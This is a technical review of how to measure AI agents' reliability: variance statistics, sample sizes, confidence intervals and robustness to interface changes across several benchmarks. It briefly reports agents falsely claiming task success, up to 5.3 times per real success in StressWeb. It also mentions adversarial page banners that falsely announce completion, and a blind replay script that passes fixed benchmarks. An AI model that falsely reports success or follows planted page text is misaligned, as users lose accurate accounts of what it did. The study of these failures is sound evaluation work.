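Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured variation between runs on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. They ran most models 64 times on each question, used a language model as the judge and counted timeouts as failures. The table shows results for two older OpenAI models with web search at GAIA's three difficulty levels. The variance within questions is calculated from the published intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and the variance between questions.

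| Level and model | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.561 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.774 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.06 | 0.662 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.06 | 0.745 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.304 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.629 |

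Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3, where its ICC was twice as high. But its variance within questions was also about twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every question on that level, so its results could vary little within or between questions. GPT-5 solved some questions almost always and others almost never, and this spread between questions raised its ICC despite the higher variance within them.

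On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the higher accuracy (77.3% against 63.5%) but the lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). The paper recommends trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC also improves, which would mean distrusting this one. GPT-5's ICC was lower partly because its results varied more between runs of the same question (a variance of about 0.09 against 0.06), and partly because they varied less between questions, as expected of a model that answers most of them correctly. Within-task variance is better for comparing agents, and the ICC is more useful for deciding whether to spend a budget on more runs or more tasks.

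The paper's estimate of the ICC is also too high when each task has few runs. It uses the variance of the tasks' average scores as the variance between tasks, but those averages still contain some noise from the runs. With five runs per task, Agent B would appear to have an ICC of about 0.17, when the true value is zero. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the published estimate falls from 0.382 with four runs to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting the noise (the variance within tasks divided by the number of runs) from the variance of the averages changes these estimates to 0.27 and 0.30. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for hard questions because their estimate doesn't stabilize with fewer, but much of that instability probably comes from the missing correction.

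An agent can have a high ICC even when many of its successes are unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks five times with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, for an ICC of 0.78. Mustahsan and colleagues use a scale that counts 0.75 or higher as good reliability. Yet of the 24 tasks Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. It failed the other 63 tasks in every run, and this consistency helped raise the ICC.

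### How many sweeps to run

To compare two agents, or one agent in two conditions, a tester needs enough sweeps to tell a real difference from noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single sweep's score. The mean of n sweeps has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such means has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference δ were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To pass the threshold in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), δ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the general formula:

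n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

With z_α/2 = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, the factor in front of σ²/δ² is about 15.7. At the median σ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference takes 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8 sweeps per agent, which rounds up to nine, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues published the same numbers. With 500 tasks and two agents, the total is 9,000 runs for a 2-point difference and 36,000 for a 1-point difference.

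Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of sweeps needed, and so does doubling σ. For a 1-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues list eight sweeps at the lowest σ they observed (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8). Agent B, whose σ is 4.9 points on 100 tasks, would need 95 sweeps to reveal a 2-point difference. The formula also assumes that σ is known. A tester who estimates it from the same sweeps needs about one more per agent, and if the formula gives only one or two sweeps, they provide almost no data for that estimate.

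This calculation ignores uncertainty about which tasks the benchmark contains. Nine sweeps can establish that one agent is 2 points better on those 500 coding tasks, but a different 500 might favour the other agent. Including this uncertainty makes the smallest detectable difference much larger. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, calculates that the smallest gap its 84 tasks can detect between a typical pair of models at 80% power is 9.2 points if the models are compared task by task. Comparing only their overall scores raises that minimum to 18.3 points.

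### More tasks or more runs

With a fixed budget, a tester gets a more precise average over a large pool of tasks by running more tasks fewer times each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Once the tester has used every available task, extra runs are the only way to gain precision.

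The advice doesn't apply to measures of repeatability, because one run per task gives no information about pass^5 or outcome consistency, however many tasks there are. A robustness test also compares the same tasks in two conditions, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining variation comes from differences in the perturbation's effect across tasks and from noise between runs of the same task.

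*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two tests that rely on this pairing. McNemar's test counts a task as "solved" if every run succeeded, and uses only the tasks that gain or lose that status between conditions. Suppose a redesigned booking form causes 12 tasks to lose it and 3 to gain it. The test statistic is (|12 − 3| − 1)² / (12 + 3) = 4.3, above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A task that dropped from four successes in five to one would be left out, because it was never "solved". The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can include such a task because it compares each task's number of successes in the two conditions.

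Pairing gives a false result if the tester first discards the tasks that the agent failed in the nominal condition. If agent B repeats the roughly 60 tasks it has just solved, it will solve only about 36 of them, even with nothing changed. The tester can avoid this problem by running all the tasks in both conditions, or by choosing tasks from one set of nominal runs and measuring the baseline on another.

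### Wilson intervals for a single task

An evaluator may want to know how reliably an agent completes a single task, such as one particular booking. The textbook 95% interval for the success rate, known as the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R), where p̂ is the proportion of R runs that succeeded. If three out of three runs succeed, p̂ is 1, the square root is 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though three runs can't establish that an agent never fails.

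The Wald interval goes wrong because it calculates the noise from the observed rate. The Wilson interval includes every true rate p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p itself. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)

For three successes in three runs, the centre is 0.72 and the half-width 0.28, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 100%. When every run succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to R/(R + z²). Five successes in a row raise it to 57% and ten to 72%. Raising it above 90% takes 35, which is more runs than most benchmarks use for any task.

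D'Oro and colleagues compared the two intervals in simulations based on results from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on their phone benchmark. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With three runs, the Wald interval contained it only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time for every number of runs.

The 25% depends partly on how D'Oro and colleagues set up the simulation. The agent had failed every run in about 68% of the recorded cases and succeeded in every run in about 32%. They assumed that the true rates behind these results were close to, but not exactly, 0 or 1, so a case with no successes in three runs got a true rate of 12.5% on average. Under that assumption, a zero-width interval at 0% or 100% never contains the true rate. If many of the cases were like agent A's tasks, with true rates of exactly 0 or 1,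 the Wald interval would do much better. A tester with three runs can't tell which assumption is right, and that is a good reason to use the Wilson interval.

### The hierarchical bootstrap for a whole benchmark

The Wilson interval treats runs as independent draws with a single success rate, so it doesn't suit a pool of runs from many different tasks. Treating GPT-5's 3,200 runs in the FRAMES study as independent would give a margin of about 1.5 points either side of its score. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that assumes this independence, but they report a margin of 8.5 points, which reflects that the runs cover only 50 questions.

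A bootstrap estimates such margins without a formula. Software draws a new dataset from the recorded results, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the score, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The choice of what to draw determines which uncertainty the interval includes. For agent A, redrawing runs within each task gives a zero-width interval, while redrawing tasks gives a margin of nearly 10 points either side.

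Benchmarks with nested tasks need resampling at several levels. In the benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built, each app has a number of scenarios (task templates), each scenario has several configurations that differ in stored data or appearance, and the agent runs each configuration several times. Their hierarchical bootstrap resamples scenarios within each app, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration. It averages the results for each app, then averages those scores across apps.

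The test used 200 simulated experiments with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. Drawing only new runs produced 95% intervals that contained the true score in 17% of experiments. This rose to 56% when configurations were drawn as well, and to 95% when scenarios were added. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of scenarios, because some were far easier than others.

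The full method can also be too cautious. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark whose scenarios and configurations were all equally hard. The full method's intervals contained the true score every time, but they were almost five times as wide as those from drawing runs alone, which contained it 86% of the time. This is probably because each scenario's average already includes noise from its runs, so drawing at every level counts some of that noise more than once.

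The tester must also decide which layers to leave fixed. D'Oro and colleagues don't redraw their 15 apps because they chose them deliberately. This means their intervals don't cover performance on other apps. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* share 11 game worlds, and an agent that misreads one world may fail all the tasks set in it. *OpenGameEval* therefore recomputes its intervals for overall scores by drawing whole worlds instead of individual tasks.

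## Changing an interface's appearance, layout and content

How much a redesign affects an agent depends partly on what its scaffold shows it. If an airline moves the confirm button on its booking page, the screenshot changes, but a text list of the page's controls may stay the same.

### Screenshots, page code and accessibility trees

An agent that works from screenshots has to find a button in the image and reply with the coordinates to click. Other scaffolds send the model the page as text. A browser stores each page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), which a scaffold can pass on as HTML. The DOM includes things that don't appear on the screen, such as hidden elements and internal names. The accessibility tree is a shorter text version that the browser generates for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It lists each control by type and name,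 such as a button called "Confirm booking". With either kind of text, the agent can usually select a control by an identifier instead of its position.

| Change | Screenshot | DOM | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | New colours and contrast | New style settings | Usually the same |
| Confirm button further down | New coordinates, or button out of view | Order may change | Order may change, name stays |
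| New label on the button | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Hidden decoy elements | Same | Changes | Changes if screen readers can reach the decoys |
| Pop-up over the form | Covers part of the form | Adds the pop-up, keeps the form | Adds the pop-up, often keeps the form |

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on simple tasks in several colour themes and languages. With both screenshots and the accessibility tree, GPT-4o completed every task in every version. With screenshots alone, it completed at most 11%, even in the default version, which was too low to show whether the dark theme mattered. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built to operate interfaces from screenshots, completed 67% of the tasks in the default version and none in the dark theme.

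### Eight versions of six apps

The main *OpenApps* experiment uses six apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, maps, a shop and a code editor. A settings file controls their appearance and content. The 15 tasks take only a few steps each, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. The check compares the complete state of the apps with the target state, so an agent fails if it adds the milk but also deletes another item.

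Ullrich and colleagues tested the default version and seven changes, applying each change to all six apps at once. Three changes affected appearance: a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a font that imitates brush handwriting. The other four affected content: a German translation, longer descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial descriptions. The adversarial text, such as a banner announcing that the task is complete, is closer to an attack than to a redesign. They completed more than 10,000 runs. The paper counts seven agents, although its main tables list six models. The table below gives average percentage success rates over all 15 tasks.

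| Model | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush font | German | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
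| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across versions of the interface, but this excludes tasks it never solved in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range was 2% to 29%, which implies that about seven tasks were kept. Excluding the unsolved tasks more than doubles the gap in percentage points between the best and worst versions, but leaves their ratio roughly the same. Kimi-VL is a small model that solved only a fifth of the tasks in the default version. GPT-4o had its lowest success rate in the default version, so its robustness ratio, which is capped at 1, would be 1 for all seven changes.

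Run-to-run noise could explain most of the variation in the two strongest models' scores between versions. Claude Sonnet 4's results had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 across repeated runs of the same task in the same version. With three runs of each of the 15 tasks, its average score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The best and worst scores from eight identical versions would differ by about 11 points on average, and the actual difference was 13. The drops in UI-TARS's score with the dark theme and Kimi-VL's with German text are too large for noise to explain.

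Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme hurt UI-TARS because of its lower contrast, but a separate test of screen sizes complicates this explanation. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, UI-TARS succeeded 69% of the time with the default theme and 6% with the dark one. At 1280 × 720, the rates were 63% and 61%. The dark theme hurt performance only on the larger screen, so a tester who used only the smaller one would have concluded that UI-TARS handles dark themes well.

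### Variation within and across versions

Ullrich and colleagues compare the effect of a new version with ordinary variation between runs by calculating two standard deviations for each task. One covers runs in a single version, and the other pools runs from all eight. If an agent always succeeds in four versions and always fails in the other four, the single-version value is 0 and the pooled value is about 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the pooled value was often more than twice the single-version one. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that tests in one fixed version overestimate reliability.

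Part of this difference appears even when the version has no effect, because a standard deviation from a few runs is often too low. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task in every version. Three runs in one version will all give the same result 73% of the time, making their standard deviation 0. On average, the standard deviation would be 0.16 for three runs in one version and 0.28 for 24 runs pooled from eight versions. A fairer comparison would use the same number of runs for both.

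### Loops, invalid actions and wrong apps

Some versions also changed how agents behaved. UI-TARS looped, repeating an action or a series of actions, nearly twice as often in the dark theme as in the default one. GPT-4o's loops typically consisted of clicking the same element repeatedly. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops, compared with 0.2 in successful runs.

Ullrich and colleagues also counted invalid actions, which they call hallucinations, such as commands that the environment doesn't have or clicks on elements that aren't there. GPT-4o produced none in the default version and an average of 0.07 per run with adversarial text. UI-TARS averaged 2.12 in the default version and 2.60 with adversarial text, but only 0.71 in the dark theme, where it looped most and succeeded least. Its most common invalid commands included "finished()" and "wait()", which look like part of the command format it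 learned in training, so some of these errors may come from the software that translates its commands rather than from the page.

Longer or misleading text led some agents to open the wrong app. Qwen2.5-VL opened an irrelevant page in 3% of default runs and in 45% of runs with adversarial text. Its success rate still rose from 8% to 10%, so opening an irrelevant page doesn't always make the run fail.

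### Independent changes in 15 phone apps

DigiWorld, a phone benchmark by D'Oro and colleagues, tests newer models on more realistic apps. Its 15 Android apps include banking, food delivery and flight booking. The agent receives only screenshots and can tap, type and scroll. Four features vary independently: the stored data (3 contacts or 50, for example), the visual theme, the screen on which the app opens and the details of the task, such as whether to send $50 or $200. Before any agent runs, software removes combinations that would make a task impossible or already complete, such as one that requires a transfer larger than the account balance. The tests use a sample of the more than 3.2 million combinations that remain.

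In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar score, with a broadly overlapping confidence interval, and GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower. To measure the effect of one feature, D'Oro and colleagues compare matched pairs of configurations that differ only in that feature. For a pair with success rates p̂₁ and p̂₂, the shift is Δ = p̂₁ − p̂₂. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average size of the shift over all pairs, whatever its direction:

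MAD = mean of |Δ|

If an agent books a flight in all three runs with a light theme and in two of three with a dark one, that pair contributes 0.33 to the MAD. Across the three models and four features, the MADs were between 0.09 and 0.21. Claude's were 0.186 for task details, 0.171 for data, 0.161 for theme and 0.144 for the opening screen. The MADs also varied between apps. For theme, Claude's was 0.051 in QwikShop, a shopping app, and 0.308 in the video app.

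MAD averages the sizes of gains and losses alike, so a value of 0.16 for the theme doesn't mean that a new theme lowers the agent's success rate by 16 points. For the same reason, random differences between runs can't cancel out. If an agent has a 10% chance of success with either theme, three runs of each will give an average absolute shift of 0.15 even though the theme has no effect. With a 50% chance, the average is 0.31. Twenty runs of each would reduce these values to about 0.08 and 0.13. D'Oro and colleagues describe a protocol with 20 runs per configuration, but their analysis of noise uses data with only three runs per configuration.

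That analysis suggests that the interface had only a small effect. Success rates for different configurations of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.19. D'Oro and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to noise between runs and estimate that the standard deviation would be 0.05 without that noise. If that is correct, the true success rates of two configurations would differ by about 0.06 on average, well below the reported MADs of 0.09 to 0.21. The 0.05 is uncertain, because their formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.28 from noise alone, more than the total they observed. Calculating the MAD for pairs of identical configurations would give a baseline to subtract. Without one, the reported MADs don't show how sensitive the models are to a theme or an opening screen.

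### One control at a time

A new theme affects the whole screen, so it is hard to tell which part caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) changes single controls on six mock Russian-language websites, including a rail ticket service and a hotel search. On the hotel site, the control for the date can be a pop-up calendar, a calendar that is always visible or a text field. The control for the number of guests can be a pop-up, a stepper with plus and minus buttons, a drop-down list or a row of buttons. The prompt and the conditions for success stay the same.

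Each version of a control writes the same event to the site's log, such as "user selected two guests". Software compares the log with the events the task requires, so the check works for every version of the page. Unlike an end-state check, it can also include intermediate steps.

The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, made from 25 of the originals. Seventy variants change one control, 12 use a dark theme, and five change three controls on the same screen. Emelyanov and colleagues define sensitivity to a control as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants, but they haven't published this difference for any control. Their leaderboard gives each of 24 combinations of model and scaffold a single score for originals and variants together. The highest is 82.2%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the OpenManus scaffold.

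The tasks were run only once with each of those combinations, which would be too little to compare controls reliably. The hotel site has eight original tasks, so if one task passed in one run and failed in the next, the measured effect of the guest counter would move by at least 12.5 points. Replacing a control also changes the page code, the number of actions and the position of other elements. A drop would show the agent did worse with the new control, but a tester would have to read the trajectories to find out whether it failed to recognize the control or to operate it.

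### Pop-ups, clutter and changed click rules

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the benchmark. The models received the HTML, the current and two previous screenshots, and a history of their actions, and they could take up to 100 steps. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. Computer science graduate students scored 100% on the same tasks in every setting. The table gives averages over the eight models.

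| Setting | Score | Steps by agents | Steps by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sites | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Clutter in the HTML: split text, hidden or decoy elements | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Clicks and text entries that fail at random (probability 0.35) | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Altered text size, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice on the page | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
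| The same double-click rule without a notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

The double-click rule caused by far the largest drops. A single click only selected the button, and without a notice the agent had to work out that it needed to click twice. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 23.4% and o4-mini, the best model on the unaltered sites, from 61.4% to 33.7%. A notice on the page helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39.0% with it and 28.9% without it, but GLM-4.6V scored about 21% either way.

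Some agents stopped early after a wrong assumption about what a click had done. Others repeated an ineffective action until they ran out of steps. Agents also claimed success too often, up to 5.3 times for every task they completed under the double-click rules. Since agents took an average of 91 steps without the notice, many runs must have come close to the 100-step limit. A higher limit might have let some of them succeed, although people needed fewer than eight steps.

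The smaller drops are harder to interpret for a single model. Bai and colleagues count 1,043 evaluations per model, which corresponds to one run of each of the 149 tasks in each of the seven settings. If results varied between runs as much as in the SWE-bench Verified study, where the median standard deviation was 1.5 points over 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.7 points for a score over 149 tasks and 3.9 points for the difference between two such scores. With clutter in the HTML, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 2.1 points and o4-mini lost 3.5, so either result could be noise. However, all eight models lost points, and their average drop of 4.1 points is about three times the 1.4-point standard deviation expected for an eight-model average, so the clutter probably made these tasks harder for agents.

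### Forty-two kinds of interface noise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested a wider range of disturbances on 172 web tasks and 35 mobile tasks. They define 42 types of noise and sort them into four groups:

- Visual noise changes what the agent sees, for example by covering part of the screen or enlarging the font.
- Temporal noise includes delays and interruptions, such as an incoming call.
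- Behavioural noise changes how the interface responds, as when a phone keyboard gets in the way.
- Logical noise consists of misleading or contradictory content.

The study compared five web agents and two mobile agents. All used GPT-5.5 except Claude Computer Use, which used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each compatible task three times on the clean interface and three times with noise. An agent passed a task in a given condition if at least one of the three attempts succeeded (pass@3). With noise, the share of tasks passed fell for all seven agents, by 13.8% to 78.6% of its clean value. The combined safety score, which reflects unsafe actions and their consequences, also fell.

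pass@3 can make the effect on a single attempt look smaller than it is. If noise lowers an agent's chance of completing a task from 90% to 60%, the single-run success rate falls by a third. But pass@3 only falls from 99.9% to 93.6%, a loss of about 6%. An agent with a small drop in this study may therefore have become much less dependable for users who give it one attempt.

The limit of ten steps per run has the opposite effect. An agent that needs nine steps to complete a task and two more to close a pop-up will fail even if it handles the pop-up perfectly, so the drop depends partly on the step limit. In *StressWeb*, where the limit was 100, pop-ups lowered the average score by about a fifth.

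Wu and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the agents' paths. Their action difference rate is based on the number of edits needed to turn the clean path into the noisy one, and it can exceed 1 when the noisy path has many extra steps. The seven agents' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Even when both the clean and the noisy run succeeded, the average was 0.81. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation, because agents also take different paths when nothing has changed. Applying the same measure to pairs of clean runs would show how much difference to expect without noise.

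### Realistic changes

The average drop across several perturbations depends heavily on which ones the tester includes. Across all six changes in *StressWeb*, the eight models kept 75% of their average score on the unaltered sites. Without the two double-click settings, they kept 86%. Most buttons on real websites work with a single click, so the second figure is probably closer to the effect of a typical redesign. Neither figure estimates how much performance users would lose, because the benchmark weights every change equally, however common it is on real sites.

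Ullrich and colleagues ran a small test with more typical designs, using three popular fonts, three popular colour palettes and translations into French, German and Spanish. The agents only had to add items to a to-do list. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time, as did UI-TARS except with the font Roboto, where its success rate fell to 33%. One poor result among ten designs suggests that ordinary styling changes are mostly harmless for such simple tasks, but that a common font can occasionally make an agent fail.

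Tests need realistic apps as well as realistic changes. D'Oro and colleagues rate *OpenApps* as only partly realistic because its apps lack the full range of functions of commercial products. Neither *OpenApps* nor DigiWorld tests the effect of moving a function to another menu or adding a step to a form, as a real upgrade might. A redesign may also change several things at once. UI-TARS scored 75% with German text, 0% with the dark theme and 11% with both, so adding the separate effects of two changes doesn't predict their combined effect.

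### Difficulty for people

A drop in performance shows a weakness in the agent only if the changed task is still about as easy as before. *StressWeb* gives the best evidence on this point because people completed every task in every setting. They needed no extra steps with clutter or shifted elements, but they needed 39% more with pop-ups and 47% more with failed actions, so some extra effort was unavoidable in the last two settings.

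The evidence is weaker for the other benchmarks. DigiWorld's automatic checks show that a task is possible, but finding a name among 50 contacts takes a person longer than finding it among three. Changing the amount of a transfer changes the correct outcome, so it isn't strictly a perturbation. In *RealGUINoise*, contradictory labels might confuse people too. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the tasks still worked after they added the noise, but the pages could still be harder to use.

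Agents may also do well with interfaces that people find hard to use. Claude Sonnet 4 had its highest score on the German version of *OpenApps*, which a user who can't read German would struggle with. The brush font is difficult to read, but four of the six models scored higher with it than with the default font. But the dark theme, which many people choose for comfort, eliminated nearly all of UI-TARS's successes. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will find the same parts of an interface easy or difficult as people do.

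## Saved scripts, skills and API calls after a version change

Agents that do the same job every week often save a procedure that worked so they can reuse it. They may save it as a script, a written workflow (often called a skill) or an example of a successful API call. Each of these preserves details of the interface as it was at the time, such as the position of a button, a selector (an expression that finds an element in the page code), a parameter name or the order of the steps.

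Suppose an airline moves the confirm button on its website. An agent that looks at the new page may take longer than usual, or fail in two runs out of ten. A script that clicks the old coordinates will fail in all ten, because it clicks whatever is there now. If nothing checks the result, the script will also continue to the next step as though the click had worked.

### Replaying a recording without looking

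D'Oro and colleagues tested an extreme case of reuse. They recorded successful runs by a frontier model and wrote a script of about 1 MB that repeats the same clicks, taps and keystrokes without reading the screen. They ran it on OSWorld (desktop tasks), MobileWorld (phone tasks) and their own DigiWorld.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
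|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld reset to the same starting state before every run, so the recorded actions still apply. The half-point lead on OSWorld is effectively a tie. On MobileWorld, the script's lead is about eight tasks. That result covers only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks, because the others needed outside services or didn't work reliably.

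In DigiWorld, the stored data, theme and opening screen vary. The script succeeded there only at simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the button stays in the same place. It failed nearly all tasks that involved searching or filtering. The experiment doesn't show which change caused the failures, but a different opening screen alone would often be enough, since the first tap would land on the wrong page.

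A short proof explains the high scores in the fixed environments. Suppose a model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and a tester records k independent runs. The script has a success to copy unless all k runs failed, which happens with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k. The environment always starts in the same state and responds in the same way to the same actions, so a copied success always succeeds again. The script's expected success rate is therefore:

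mean over tasks of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

The script's success rate is the agent's pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. If the agent has some chance of success on every task, the tester can bring that rate as close to 100% as they like by recording more runs.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because Claude Opus 4.6 had to find those sequences before the script could copy them. The model may have read the screen to find them or seen similar recordings in training, and the score doesn't show which. A high score on a fixed benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent can cope with a changed interface.

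The script could also serve as a control in a robustness test. If it still succeeds after a redesign, the redesign didn't change the actions the task requires.

### Expired tasks on live websites

Benchmarks that use live websites are much harder to pass by replaying a recording, but their tasks go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites with recorded solutions. They found that 47% were either no longer possible or had an outdated recorded solution. Some tasks with outdated solutions may still be possible by another route.

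WebVoyager, a newer benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. *Fara-7B* (2025) removed about 48 tasks as impossible and updated the dates in another 50, which together make up about 15% of the benchmark. Reference answers also go out of date. In a set of 100 public tasks, *WebFovea* (2026) counts 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition. Another 16 tasks used sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network, though other testers might have been able to.

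Failing an expired task doesn't show that an agent lacks robustness, because the correct outcome no longer exists. But testers disagree about which tasks have expired. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that Browser Use's developers excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were merely difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a cookie recipe with a five-star rating to one with at least 4.5 stars.

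Such choices can change a score substantially. An agent that solves 500 of the 643 tasks scores 78%. If it failed all 55 excluded tasks, removing them would raise its score to 85%.

Maintainers can limit the problem in several ways. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved expired dates into the future and ran all its models in the same period. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) checks the information an agent finds instead of the route it took, so a redesigned menu doesn't invalidate the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits to regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks in its benchmark, and to archiving every version so that old results remain interpretable.

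Even a well-maintained live benchmark is a poor way to measure the effect of a redesign, because the layout, the data and the tasks may all change between two tests.

### Three versions of GitLab

A tester who hosts the website can upgrade the software and keep the data. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) did this with GitLab, a web application for storing and reviewing code. The study started with version 15.7 and used GitLab's official upgrade procedure to create copies running versions 16.11 and 18.9. All 180 GitLab tasks from the WebArena-Verified benchmark still worked on both.

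Version 16.0 introduced a new navigation design, and 16.11 moved project information into a sidebar. To reach a project's commit history (its list of saved changes) in 15.7, a user clicks a link labelled "48 Commits" in the project summary. Version 16.11 has a "History" button instead, and 18.9 has the same button in another place. A script that searched for the text "48 Commits" would fail after the upgrade, but it would also have failed in 15.7 once someone added another commit.

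El Hattami and colleagues compared three ways of saving experience, all with GPT-5.3 Codex as the model. Agent Workflow Memory turns past runs into written workflows and adds them to the prompt. ReasoningBank turns past runs into general lessons about strategy and adds those to the prompt. SKILL.nb, their own method, saves workflows as notebooks that contain instructions, code and checks. Each method ran on the new versions once with an empty memory and once with the memory it had built on 15.7. The table gives the share of the 180 tasks solved.

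| Method | 16.11, started empty | 16.11, memory from 15.7 | 18.9, started empty | 18.9, memory from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The old memory lowered Agent Workflow Memory's score by 14.4 points on both new versions and ReasoningBank's by about 11. These losses are probably real, because even if every task were a coin toss, the difference between two sweeps of 180 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 5.3 points. When they started with empty memory, all three methods did better on the new versions than on 15.7, so the new versions were not harder in themselves. El Hattami and colleagues found in the logs that the old memories often relied on page layouts or identifiers for clickable elements that no longer matched.

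These results don't prove that an outdated memory is worse than none. The runs that started with an empty memory could build one up from tasks on the new version, but in the other runs the researchers restored the old memory before every task and discarded anything new. Part of the gap may therefore come from the lost chance to learn. CodeAct, an agent without lasting memory, would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers didn't include it in the upgrade test. In their main benchmark, which uses the old version of GitLab, CodeAct solved 31.2% of the GitLab tasks, less than either method solved with outdated memory on the new versions.

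### How SKILL.nb uses its checks

Each step of a SKILL.nb workflow has a short statement of its purpose, a written procedure and, if the step has proved stable, code that carries it out. One check runs before the step and another runs after it. For example, the check after opening a form for a merge request (a proposal to combine two branches of code) confirms that the page has the right address and shows fields for both branches.

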